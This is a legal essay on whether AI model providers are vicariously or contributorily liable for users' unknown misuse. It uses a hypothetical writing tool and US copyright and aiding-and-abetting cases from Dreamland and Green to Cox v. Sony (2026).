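# Liability of AI model providers for downstream misuse they did not know about: the control test in vicarious liability

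## What it means to answer for someone else's wrong

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. For example, an employer has to pay for damage that a careless delivery driver causes on the job. United States law has two main forms of it. Vicarious liability rests on the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, above all on control, and the plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant knew of the wrong or was at fault. Contributory liability requires that the defendant took part in the wrong with a culpable state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. Companies that develop AI models and supply them to other businesses raise an awkward question for both forms. If someone further down the chain uses the model to break the law without the company's knowledge, can a court hold the company liable because it had the power to stop the misuse?

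### The chain from provider to victim

A model provider is a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and supplies it to others. A deployer is a business that builds the model into its own product or service, and a user is the person who uses that product. The victim is anyone harmed by what the user, or sometimes the deployer, does. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe a longer chain of eight stages, from the songs and books that people wrote, through data collection, training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), to the deployed service, its output, and the adjustments developers make afterwards. They separate these stages because at each one a company or user, not necessarily the same one, makes choices with legal consequences. They call a model on its own "an inert artifact". Someone has to put it into service before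 most people can use it.

With hosted access, the model runs on servers the provider operates, and the deployer's software sends requests to it, usually through a programming interface (API). With open weights, the provider releases the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and others run and alter the model on their own machines. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a business that modifies a model can undo the provider's safety work, for instance by overriding the training that made the model refuse to advise on acquiring chemical weapons. They think the risks may be greater where the provider has released the weights, and they doubt that any provider could foresee every modification.

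Suppose a provider sells hosted access to its model to a deployer, which uses the model to build a writing tool. One user gets the tool to reproduce the full lyrics of a copyrighted song and posts them on a website. Another has it write letters that pose as a bank's and trick the recipients into sending money. The provider knows of neither use. Nobody has complained to it, and none of its staff has seen the requests. In a variant of the case, the deployer runs open weights on its own computers, so the requests never reach the provider's servers.

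### Three routes to the provider

The song's publisher and the people who lost money could each try to hold the provider liable in three ways. They could claim that the provider itself did wrong, for example by making the infringing copy or by carelessly releasing a model that was too easy to use for fraud. They could bring a vicarious claim, based on the provider's relationship with the deployer or the user. Or they could bring a contributory claim, arguing that the provider took part in the user's wrong.

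Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Agency on Respondeat Superior*, a teaching text, distinguishes liability for failing to protect someone from vicarious liability. A defendant who had a duty to protect the plaintiff and did not take reasonable care is liable for that failure, even though a third party inflicted the injury. A vicarious defendant is liable because of its relationship with the wrongdoer, even if it breached no duty of care. Schepler and Wolf (2013) therefore class vicarious liability as strict liability, or "liability without fault". A provider could take every precaution and still lose a vicarious claim. Schepler and Wolf trace the best-known form of vicarious liability to the law of master and servant, where early common-law courts made the master pay without proof of fault because they believed a master could control what the servant physically did.

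An early internet lawsuit involved all three routes to liability, in a chain much like the writing tool's. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted works by the church's founder to an online discussion group. He used a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 paying users, which reached the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. The copyright holders sued Erlich, Klemesrud and Netcom. The federal trial judge, Whyte (1995), in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc*, considered each claim against Netcom separately. The direct claim failed because Netcom's system automatically copied whatever came through it, and Whyte thought infringement needed "some element of volition or causation". The contributory claim survived for the period after the plaintiffs had warned Netcom. The vicarious claim failed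 because the plaintiffs could not show a financial benefit, rather than for lack of control.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in one respect. Erlich supplied the text that Netcom passed on, whereas a user who asks a writing tool for lyrics may type only the title and have the model produce the words. A publisher could therefore argue more forcefully than the *Netcom* plaintiffs that the provider made the copy. If a court agreed, the infringement would be the provider's own, and the court would not need to ask whether the provider controlled the user.

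Vicarious and contributory claims both require an underlying wrong by someone else. "There can be no contributory infringement by a defendant without direct infringement by another," Whyte wrote, and his test for vicarious liability likewise presupposes "a primary infringer". The publisher must therefore first show that the user infringed. If the user had quoted two lines in a review, and that was fair use (copying that the Copyright Act permits), the provider would not be liable, however much control it had over the tool. This is one reason why, as Lee and colleagues observe, the secondary liability of a system's creator can depend on the prompts that users supply. For the fraud claim, the plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the user made a statement knowing it was false, and that someone relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, so a letter that was never sent would not be enough.

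When lawyers describe vicarious liability as liability without knowledge, they mean without the defendant's knowledge, which here is the provider's. The plaintiff must still prove whatever the underlying wrong requires of the user who committed it. For fraud, that includes the user's guilty mind. Copyright infringement requires no intent, so a user who sincerely believes that the lyrics are free to copy still infringes.

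### "Right, ability, or duty to control"

Encyclopedic summaries stretch vicarious liability beyond employers to anyone with the "right, ability, or duty to control" what the wrongdoer was doing. If that were the test, a provider of hosted access might be liable for its users' misuse. It can refuse a request or close an account, which is surely some ability to control, and on this wording ability alone is enough. The summaries cite *Netcom*, which in turn cites the Nimmer treatise on copyright.

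The phrase is not in the opinion. Whyte wrote that a defendant is vicariously liable if it "has the right and ability to control the infringer's acts" and also "receives a direct financial benefit from the infringement". He cited Nimmer for the point that knowledge is an element of contributory infringement but not of vicarious liability. The summaries place their citation after a sentence making that same point about knowledge, which it supports. A reader who assumes the citation also covers the definition will attribute to Whyte a test he never stated, one that uses "or" where he wrote "and" and leaves out financial benefit.

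The plaintiffs argued that under "netiquette", the informal customs of the early internet, an access provider had a duty to act against infringement, and that if the nearest provider failed to act, the next one up the line had to. Whyte's opinion recounts this argument along with the other evidence about Netcom's right to control its users, but he did not make duty a test. In a footnote, he rejected the suggestion that Netcom's practice of stopping other abusive postings had raised the standard of care it owed under the Copyright Act.

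The phrase runs together three tests from three bodies of law. In agency law, which governs employers and others who act through people working on their behalf, the test is the right to control. In a case about the care of a property, the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2016) described this as the right to control the details of the work, and added that the right must extend to the specific activity from which the injury arose. Under its test, someone alleging agency must prove that the principal could both assign the task and direct the means of doing it. Applied to the fraudulent letters, this demanding test would require the provider to have a right to direct how the deployer ran its tool or how the user wrote.

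Copyright has a looser test of control and a further requirement. In *Netcom* the plaintiffs relied on subscriber terms that reserved a right to take action, a ban on infringement, more than a thousand past account suspensions, and Netcom's ability to delete particular postings. Their expert said an easy software change would let Netcom identify postings by certain people or containing certain words. Netcom answered that the speed and volume of traffic made screening impossible. Judge Whyte thought the evidence was sufficient for a jury, although nobody had shown that software could tell an infringing posting from a lawful one. He did not think it mattered that Erlich had no contract with Netcom, because Netcom could control Erlich's use of its system indirectly by controlling Klemesrud's. No one supposed that Netcom directed Erlich's work as an employer might.

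The copyright plaintiff must also prove a direct financial benefit, meaning a gain tied to the infringement itself. Netcom charged a fixed fee, and Whyte saw no evidence that infringing posts made its service more valuable or attracted subscribers. The vicarious claim therefore failed, though the following year an appeals court reversed one of the rulings he had relied on for the financial benefit analysis.

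Akerman, a law firm that has written on whether AI providers answer for what users do, gives the same two elements but describes the primary actor's conduct as "infringing (or wrongful)", as though the copyright test covered wrongs in general. That is questionable, because Whyte was stating a rule for copyright infringement. The publisher can invoke the rule over the lyrics, but the victims of the letters may not be able to, and if they can't, they must meet the stricter test from agency law.

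The "duty to control" belongs to negligence, the law of carelessness. The New York Appellate Digest (2015) reports a decision restating the general rule that the common law imposes no duty to control third persons, and that liability for their negligence arises where the defendant has authority to control them. The defendant, Queens Village, had arranged to transfer a patient to an interim facility rather than simply releasing him. A majority of the judges thought this gave it enough control to owe the plaintiff a duty of care. In such a case, control creates a duty, but the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A defendant who loses pays for its own carelessness, so the claim is not vicarious. Including a "duty to control" in a definition of vicarious liability therefore confuses a rule that requires fault with one that does not.

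### Degrees of knowledge

Lawyers distinguish several kinds of knowledge. Actual knowledge is awareness of the fact itself, as when someone at the provider has read the lyrics request and understood it. Constructive knowledge, usually phrased as "should have known", is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known. Wilful blindness is believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding finding out. Courts often treat it as equivalent to actual knowledge.

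The contributory claim in *Netcom* depended on these differences. Nobody disputed that Netcom was unaware of Erlich's infringement until it received the plaintiffs' letter on 29 December 1994. Netcom did not look at the postings after that, though it admitted that the copyright notices on them would have led it to investigate. Whyte held that this raised a real question whether it should have known. He added that if an operator cannot reasonably verify a complaint, because the copying may be fair use or the complainant will not supply documents, its ignorance is reasonable and it is not liable for contributory infringement. His "should have known" standard predates the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* and is not a safe guide to what a contributory claim requires today.

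Liability also depends on when the provider knew of the infringement. Netcom wanted the judge to consider only what it knew when it agreed to serve Klemesrud, as courts had done with landlords who let premises to someone who later infringed. Whyte refused because Netcom, unlike a landlord, kept some control over the use of its system. He looked instead at what Netcom knew while it was providing the service. By the same reasoning, a provider of hosted access is exposed to liability for as long as it answers requests, and a letter from the song's publisher could change its legal position at any time. A provider that released open weights a year ago looks more like the landlord.

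The provider in the example has no actual knowledge of either wrong and is not avoiding such knowledge. It surely knows that some users of some writing tools will misuse them, but not that this user is copying this song. Whether it should have known more would depend on facts such as what its automated filters had flagged. Even complete and blameless ignorance, however, is no defence to a vicarious claim if the plaintiff proves the right kind of control and, in copyright, the benefit as well.

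### What an early ruling decides

It is easy to make too much of an early ruling in a lawsuit. In a motion to dismiss, the defendant argues that the claim fails even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. The judge therefore assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If they would, the case continues, but the plaintiff has not yet proved anything. A dismissal can settle a point of law, but it may also mean only that the plaintiff left out a necessary allegation.

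Klemesrud's part of *Netcom* illustrates this. He moved for judgment on the pleadings, so Whyte had to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations, though not their bare legal conclusions. Klemesrud had offered to delete the postings if the plaintiffs sent him the originals and they matched, and Whyte thought this raised a question about control. But the complaint did not allege that Klemesrud's fees varied with what Erlich posted, or that he profited from it in any other way, so the vicarious claim failed. The plaintiffs got thirty days to amend it.

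Netcom's own motion was for summary judgment, which comes later in a case, when the judge looks at evidence. Even then, the judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find for the other side. So Whyte ruled only that a jury could have found that Netcom had the right and ability to control Erlich. Netcom later settled, and no jury ever made that finding.

The same care is needed with the AI cases. In *Garcia*, a suit over a chatbot, the court held that the plaintiff had "sufficiently alleged" that the defendants knew the risks of their product and released it anyway (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). On those allegations, the defendants owed a duty to reduce the risk or see that others took precautions. The plaintiff still had to prove that they knew. Because the duty arose from the defendants' own decision to release the product, the ruling is not authority either way on whether a provider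 must answer for someone else's wrong.

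## The view that control and profit are enough

Supporters of this view think that a business that profited from a wrong it could have stopped should pay for the damage, whether or not it knew. They rely on copyright law, where judges have for about a century held dance halls, shops and later an internet company liable for infringements by people who were not their employees. Some of those defendants did not know about the infringement. If a department store must pay for bootleg records that it neither made nor chose, supporters see no reason to excuse a model provider whose own computers carry out every request.

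### How judges took the doctrine beyond employment

The first cases concerned dance halls. In *Dreamland Ball Room v. Shapiro, Bernstein & Co*, the operators of a hall hired an orchestra through its leader for $37 a night, and the orchestra played "Mississippi Mud" and other songs without the copyright owners' permission. The operators said that they had no control over the players or the choice of songs, and did not know the songs were under copyright. Evans (1929) held them liable because the orchestra played for their profit, even though it was an independent contractor, meaning someone who takes on a job but decides how to do it. He relied on several earlier cases and gave no reasons of his own. A law review note on the decision, *Agency-Liability for Infringement of Copyright by Independent Contractor*, contrasted it with the ordinary rule of agency, under which an employer who chooses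 a contractor with care is not usually liable for the contractor's wrongs.

Courts did, however, excuse a landlord who let premises at a fixed rent without knowing that the tenant would infringe, did not supervise the tenant, contributed nothing to the infringement and gained nothing else from it. A federal appeals court in New York later had to decide whether a chain of department stores was more like the landlord or the dance hall. The opinion by Kaufman (1963), in *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Company*, is still the starting point for vicarious liability in copyright.

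Green had let another company, Jalen, run the record departments in twenty-three of its stores, in some of them for thirteen years. Jalen made and sold bootleg copies of hit records. Under the contracts, Jalen's staff had to obey whatever rules Green issued, and Green could dismiss any of them for misconduct in its "unreviewable discretion". Green took 10 or 12 per cent of Jalen's gross receipts. The money went into Green's tills, customers got a receipt with Green's name, and Jalen's name appeared nowhere in the stores. The trial judge found that Green did not know the records were unauthorised, and dismissed the claim against it.

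Kaufman reversed. He thought the arrangement was closer to employment than to a lease, and held that a defendant may be liable, even without actual knowledge, when it has both the right and ability to supervise and "an obvious and direct financial interest" in the use of the copyrighted work. Green seems to have used its powers very little. Jalen ordered and paid for the stock and supervised the sales staff from day to day, so a court applying the agency test, which focuses on control over the details of the work, could easily have found Green not liable.

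Keeton (1994), in *Polygram Intern. Pub., Inc. v. Nevada/TIG, Inc*, later explained how far the two tests had diverged. Copyright law drops the requirement of control over the "manner and means" of the work. In a music case, he thought, it is enough that the defendant could forbid any music unless someone shows that the copyright holder has agreed. The procedure also favours plaintiffs. To decide whether one person is another's employee, a jury usually has to weigh many factors together. Copyright plaintiffs need to establish only control and benefit, and since *Green* most courts have decided both on summary judgment.

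Columbia Artists Management managed concert performers and set up hundreds of local non-profit associations to provide audiences for them. In 1965, the artists at one association's concert performed a Gershwin song without permission. In *Gershwin Publishing Corporation v. Columbia Artists Management, Inc*, Anderson (1971) accepted that the company had "no formal power to control" either the association or the artists. But the association looked to it for direction, which put the company "in a position to police" the performers. The company took up to a quarter of each artist's fee for creating the audience, and 15 per cent of what remained if it also managed the artist. It knew what was going on, since it printed the programmes and deliberately did not try to clear the rights. Anderson held it liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement.

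A case about a flea market in Fresno, California, addressed the other element, profit. The market's operator, Cherry Auction, could exclude any vendor "for any reason, at any time", patrolled the site and controlled the public's access to it. It took no commission on sales, but it charged vendors a daily rent and customers an entrance fee, and earned more from parking and food. It also knew that vendors were selling counterfeit recordings, of which the sheriff had seized more than 38,000 in a single raid. The trial judge compared Cherry Auction to an absentee landlord and dismissed the case, and Whyte relied on that ruling in *Netcom*. Schroeder (1996) reversed it in *Fonovisa Inc. v. Cherry Auction Inc*, holding that the cheap counterfeits were a "draw" for paying customers, as the band had been for the dance hall, and that this was enough financial benefit for the claim to proceed.

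Napster let people exchange music files directly with each other and kept only a central index of the file names. It could search the index and bar users, but it could not read the files. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the appeals court treated the index as the "premises" that Napster could police, and accepted that Napster benefited financially from the infringing files available on its system. It concluded that the record companies would probably win on vicarious liability. The trial judge had also found that Napster had actual knowledge, partly because its co-founder Sean Parker had mentioned a need to remain ignorant in a document.

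The Supreme Court's shortest statement of the doctrine, in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), is that a defendant infringes vicariously if it profits from direct infringement and declines to exercise a right to stop or limit it. Supporters like this formula because it mentions neither employment nor knowledge. But the Court was only describing the law, not applying it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, recounts that Grokster and its fellow defendant, StreamCast, distributed file-sharing software that they could not control afterwards. They earned advertising income that rose with use and tried to attract Napster's former users. The Court ruled against them for inducing infringement and did not decide whether they were vicariously liable. It is also unclear whether a company that never suspected infringement has "declined" to stop it, though Green had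 declined only in the sense that it never checked.

For a provider that knew nothing, the older cases, *Dreamland* and *Green*, are the better precedents because their outcomes depended on the rule that knowledge is unnecessary. Judges stated the same rule in the cases against Columbia Artists, Cherry Auction and Napster, but those defendants all knew, so it did not affect the outcome. When Congress was revising the Copyright Act in 1976, a House committee considered exempting the proprietors of establishments from liability for infringements by independent contractors. As Ochoa relates, the committee refused, and it described the existing law broadly, saying that for performances, supervising the place was enough control and the benefit could be "direct or indirect".

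### Why ignorance should be no excuse

Keeton offers the fullest argument from fairness. He wrote that it is ordinarily fair to make someone who seeks to profit from an enterprise bear the kinds of loss that are predictable in it, even when other people's acts cause them. These losses are a cost of doing business, and the enterprise can spread them among those who gain from it, for instance through its prices, whereas an injured stranger cannot. The argument does not require the enterprise to know about a particular wrong. A model provider can charge all its users slightly more without knowing which of them will copy a song, just as an insurer can set premiums without knowing which houses will burn down.

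Supporters also say that prevention is cheap for the party in charge. Kaufman thought that Green could police its concession and that liability would encourage it to do so, thereby "placing responsibility where it can and should be effectively exercised". In Keeton's case, the defendant, Interface, organised a computer trade show in Las Vegas at which exhibitors played copyrighted songs. A licence covering the whole show would have cost Interface about $4,000, and the show brought in more than $44 million.

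Where inspection would be a burden, the defendant can protect itself by contract. Green had already made Jalen promise to cover any claims arising from the concession. Kaufman quoted a 1957 report in *Variety* that, after an earlier ruling on record sales, a number of retailers and chain stores were refusing to stock records without guarantees against unpaid licence fees. This is perhaps the most practical argument for the view, because a store that knows nothing about copyright can still refuse to deal with suppliers who won't give such guarantees. Whether liability would make AI companies more careful is a separate and partly economic question.

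A supplier's promise is worthless if the supplier has no money, so someone else must bear the loss. Kaufman thought it would serve copyright's purposes better to put the risk of Jalen's insolvency on Green than on the songs' owners. The Supreme Court made a related point in *Grokster*: when huge numbers of people use one product to infringe, suing them all may be impossible, and the product's distributor may be the only practical target. On their own, both arguments would justify holding too many parties liable, since a landlord or a bank may also be solvent and easy to find. The requirements of control and profit are supposed to limit who is liable. Douglas (1929) used four marks to identify the partners in an enterprise: control, ownership, profits and losses. Kaufman required much less than partnership, since Green had control and a share of the takings but did not own Jalen's business,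 and its percentage of gross receipts gave it no share of any losses.

The last reason is that a rule requiring knowledge would reward companies for not looking. Kaufman foresaw large stores setting up "dummy" concessions and "shielding their own eyes" while collecting the proceeds. He quoted an earlier court's remark that copyright would be worth little if a defendant could escape damages by "merely refraining from making inquiry".

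Wilful blindness, which an opponent could raise in reply, covers only part of this, because a store that never thinks to ask has not deliberately avoided anything. Supporters want the store to pay in that case too, which is where their view is most severe. Kaufman acknowledged complaints that strict liability in copyright was harsh, and cited a dissent by Learned Hand, one of the most respected American judges of the twentieth century.

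### The writing tool as a record department

In the example of the writing tool that reproduced song lyrics, suppose the provider forbids infringement and fraud in its usage policy, logs requests, filters the model's output, can close any account, and charges the deployer for each request. A supporter of this view would say that the provider has more control than Green had.

The usage policy corresponds to Green's rules. Moore's 1977 opinion in *Famous Music Corp. v. Bay State Harness Horse Racing & Breeding Ass'n* suggests that banning infringement does not protect the provider. A racetrack hired a contractor to supply background music. Its president refused to buy a licence from ASCAP, which collects fees for many songwriters, and had instructed staff to tell the contractor not to play any ASCAP songs. The contractor played some anyway, and the racetrack had to pay. Moore reasoned that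 proprietors could otherwise profit from countless violations by "merely claiming ignorance". The racetrack had more warning than the provider, however, because two earlier lawsuits over unlicensed music had ended in settlements.

The logs and filters correspond to Napster's index but reveal more. Napster saw only file names, which users had typed and sometimes misspelt. The provider's servers handle the request and every word of the lyrics. No employee reads them, but a program could compare the output with a database of songs, though it might not be able to tell an infringing copy from a licensed one or a fair use. Keeton's version of the test is especially useful to the publisher here because it requires only the power to veto. An executive of Interface conceded that the company could have banned all music from its show. A provider could likewise have its model refuse to reproduce the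 full lyrics of any song until someone shows permission. That would frustrate some lawful users, but on Keeton's reasoning the power to do it would count as control.

Supporters of this view would compare a provider that keeps no logs to the store that chooses not to look. The comparison is unfair to a provider that deletes requests to protect its customers' privacy, although the publisher would reply that filters can work without anyone storing the requests.

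The provider's power to close accounts matches Cherry Auction's right to expel vendors. The provider may not be able to identify the user, but it can cut off the deployer or insist that the deployer remove the user. Whyte accepted this kind of indirect control in *Netcom*.

On profit, supporters point to the charge per request. Green earned its percentage on every record, bootleg or legitimate, and the provider earns its fee on every request, lawful or not. Netcom charged a fixed subscription, so its revenue did not rise each time a subscriber infringed. But a request for lyrics may cost exactly as much as a request for a recipe, and some later judges have wanted a closer link between the infringement and the money.

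Commentary on AI partly supports this argument. In an analysis first presented in 2023, Lee and colleagues declined to say who in the supply chain should be liable, but they observed that choices at one point in the chain affect the copyright risks of others, and that compliance depends on coordination between upstream and downstream parties. They also listed legal compliance among the aims of the adjustments developers make after deployment. Like Green, a model trainer with a continuing contract can therefore set terms for the downstream business and change them when something goes wrong.

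Keeton's fairness argument would also apply to the people who lost money to the fraudulent letters, because losses from fraud are predictable in the business of selling text, and the provider collected its fee for the letters too. But he described the looser control test as distinctive to copyright, and none of the judges discussed here had to consider extending it to fraud.

### Supervising premises and serving strangers

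The obvious objection is that Green supervised a shop. It had floors, managers and a long relationship with one concessionaire, whereas a provider sells access to many businesses it has never met and knows even less about their users. Calling both relationships "control" seems to stretch the word.

Supporters can reply that judges have already applied the test to crowds. Interface's show had over 2,000 exhibitors and filled more than 2.5 million square feet in seven convention centres and hotels. Ten to twelve employees walked the aisles to check that exhibitors followed the rules, and a vice-president said that policing every violation would be impractical. Judge Keeton nonetheless found that Interface had the right and ability to control its exhibitors. His finding has limited authority. The copyright owners had already lost because they failed to prove that the performers lacked permission,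 and he addressed control only in case a higher court disagreed on that point. He also thought that reasonable people could differ about trade shows.

*Napster* extends the reply, since the users were strangers to the company and it controlled a list of file names instead of physical premises. In *Back to the Future*, Frackman and Goldman (2001) read the decision as confirming that traditional copyright principles apply to the internet. They were the record companies' lead counsel and admitted their bias.

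In discussing contributory liability, Ochoa distinguishes selling a product from running a service. The maker of a video recorder has no further involvement with the buyer, while a service provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can end it. A provider of hosted access may not know the deployer's customers, but it handles each of their requests, and they get no output unless its servers respond. On this argument, the power to refuse requests is what matters, and a provider can have it without knowing the users.

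*Napster* only partly supports this view. The appeals court said that Napster's power to police was "cabined by the system's current architecture", and it narrowed the injunction for that reason. It also required the record companies to tell Napster which works were on its system before Napster had a duty to block them. A provider that has received no complaint could argue that even in *Napster* the duty to act covered only works that somebody had named. The publisher's best answer is that the notice requirement was a term of the injunction, and that the court said in the same passage that Napster may be vicariously liable for failing to use its ability to patrol.

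This view is much harder to apply to a provider of open weights, which can't cut anyone off and earns nothing per use. Even if its licence terms forbid infringement, its position is close to the landlord's. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company could escape liability by giving up the power to prevent harm. Ochoa describes how, after *Napster*, Grokster and StreamCast similarly tried to avoid liability by offering software that did not depend on a central index. They lost, but only because the Supreme Court found that they intended people to use it for infringement.

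## The view that a provider must intend or knowingly assist the misuse

Opponents argue that liability should depend on intent. They think the supplier of a general-purpose tool should be liable for a customer's wrong only if it culpably took part, by encouraging the wrong or knowingly assisting it. In their view, merely having the power to stop a stranger is not taking part. Contributory liability follows this idea, but in copyright cases the Supreme Court has required more than knowing assistance since March 2026.

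### Selling things that people can misuse

The Kalem Company paid a writer to read the novel *Ben Hur* and describe parts of it, filmed the scenes, and sold the film to wholesalers. When the owners of the rights sued, Kalem argued that it had only sold the film and had not shown it. The Supreme Court held Kalem liable in 1911. In a passage that Ochoa quotes, the Court said that a seller of liquor does not become an accomplice through "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" that the buyer plans to use it unlawfully, but that Kalem had advertised its film for the infringing use, which was also the film's main use. Selling through wholesalers did not protect Kalem, so a supplier can be liable for a wrong it encouraged even if it was at some distance from that wrong.

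Sony did much less to encourage copying. Universal and Disney sued it over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because some buyers would use the machine to infringe copyright. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. The majority borrowed a patent law rule about staple articles of commerce, meaning ordinary goods with many uses, and held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the majority considered fair use, and the children's television host Mr. Rogers testified that he was happy for families to record his show.

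Justice Stevens, who wrote for the majority, wanted copyright protection to be effective without restricting unrelated trade. That concern is still the main argument for the view. If the maker of a dual-use product had to pay whenever someone misused it, the maker might withdraw the product or make it much less useful, which would harm people who used it lawfully.

In the meantime, lower courts used a broader test from *Gershwin*, a case against Columbia Artists. Under that test, a contributory infringer is someone who, "with knowledge of the infringing activity, induces, causes or materially contributes" to it. This covered defendants who had never encouraged infringement but kept helping after they found out about it. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), an appeals court applied the test to computer systems. An operator could be liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material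 was available on its system, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and continued to provide access. Under a test like this, a complaint could expose a provider to contributory liability by giving it notice of the infringement, as the plaintiffs' letter did in *Netcom*.

### Inducement in *Grokster*

Grokster and StreamCast knew that people used their file-sharing software mainly to infringe. The film and music companies had notified them of 8 million copyrighted files. But they could not tell from the software which files people were copying or when, and an appeals court excused them for that reason. The Supreme Court unanimously set this ruling aside in 2005 because there was other evidence that the two companies wanted people to infringe. According to Justice Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, StreamCast asked in a proposed advertisement where Napster's users had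 gone when "the lights went off". Its chief technology officer hoped the company would get sued, for the publicity. Both companies also answered users who asked for help playing copyrighted films.

Souter held that someone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows. The plaintiff must show this purpose through the distributor's clear statements or other active steps. According to the headnotes in the Supreme Court Reporter (2009), knowing about infringement is not enough, and neither is providing ordinary services such as technical support and product updates. A model provider therefore does not induce misuse merely by helping deployers fix errors and sending them new versions of the model.

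Neither company had tried to filter out infringing files, and both earned more from advertising as use increased. A supporter of the control test would consider those two facts nearly enough to establish liability. Souter treated them only as support for the other evidence of intent and warned that neither would have been enough alone.

### *Cox v. Sony*

In the next major case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Sony was a plaintiff rather than the defendant. Justice Thomas recounts the facts. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to detect illegal file-sharing, and over roughly two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices. Each gave an IP address, a number that Cox could match to a subscriber's account. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service,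 and after thirteen notices it could terminate the subscriber's service. In that period it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The music companies produced messages in which Cox employees preferred to protect subscription revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement identified to it.

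A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works, found that it had acted wilfully, and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox had gained no direct financial benefit from the infringement. It upheld the contributory claim, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough for liability. It also ordered a new assessment of damages.

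On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Thomas's opinion. He held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or offered a service "tailored to infringement", meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, though half-heartedly, and internet access has many lawful uses.

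Knowledge alone therefore no longer makes a supplier contributorily liable in United States copyright law, even when it knows of particular repeat infringers and keeps serving them. Contributory liability now requires intent, while vicarious liability requires no guilty state of mind. Lawyers' usual explanation, that contributory liability requires knowledge and vicarious liability does not, is therefore out of date for copyright. Rub (2026) writes in *The Cox Shock* that Thomas "essentially dismantled" the test the appeals courts had used for decades.

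Thomas gave few reasons for treating the list as complete. As Ochoa points out, he took it from a concurrence in *Grokster* in which Justice Ginsburg wrote for only three justices and did not suggest that the list was complete. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, also think the majority misdescribed precedent, and they say it "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", but they defend the result. In their view, an access provider is no more an accomplice than the power company or a shop that sells network cables, and a rule that made such businesses liable would be impossible to administer.

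Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, argues that the protection extends to companies with a continuing relationship that might allow them to monitor customers, and that AI developers should benefit too. He thinks liability should generally rest with whoever is directly responsible, because the threat of huge damages for other people's misconduct could stop useful products from being developed. The comparison with the power company seems weaker for hosted access, since a power company neither sees what its customers write nor writes it for them. But under the majority's rule, liability depends on what the supplier encouraged and whether the service has substantial lawful uses, not on how much the supplier can see.

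### Justice Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no good reason to limit contributory liability to two theories. In *Grokster*, the Court had expressly left room for other fault-based rules from judge-made common law. She would have applied one of them, aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for intentionally helping another commit a wrong.

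Sotomayor's test also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer it from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may count as intending to help even without wanting anyone to be shot. Cox did not have that kind of certainty about any person, because the notices identified a connection, which a whole household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might share. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet companies with thousands of users of their own, and Sotomayor thought Cox neither controlled those companies nor knew which of their users infringed. A model provider that serves the public through deployers could make much the same argument.

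She also objected that the majority's rule would protect a company that sold a connection to a customer who announced that another provider had cut him off for piracy. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields internet companies from some copyright claims if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. She argued that companies have little reason to seek this protection if serving known infringers carries no liability. Thomas replied that the Act creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable. His reading of the text is fair, but it does not explain why Congress would have offered access providers a defence they hardly needed.

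### Aiding and abetting outside copyright

The victims of the fraudulent bank letters in the writing-tool example cannot use copyright law. They would have to argue that the provider aided and abetted the fraud, and two recent Supreme Court decisions would make that difficult.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the family of a man killed by a member of ISIS at a nightclub in Turkey sued several social media companies. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, failed to remove its accounts, and promoted its posts through their algorithms. They sued under a federal statute that covers anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" to an act of international terrorism. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held unanimously that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary,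 and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. It ordered the case dismissed because the companies had treated ISIS no differently from their billion or more other users.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, the Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided unlawful sales to traffickers who armed the drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse of their products, but Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly violate gun laws. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico on 5 June 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025). Justice Kagan's opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), restates the law in terms that favour model providers. A plaintiff normally has to identify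 a specific wrong that the defendant helped with. Failing to act rarely counts as assistance unless the defendant had an independent duty to act. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice by selling to everyone on the same terms, even if it knows that some buyers will misuse the goods.

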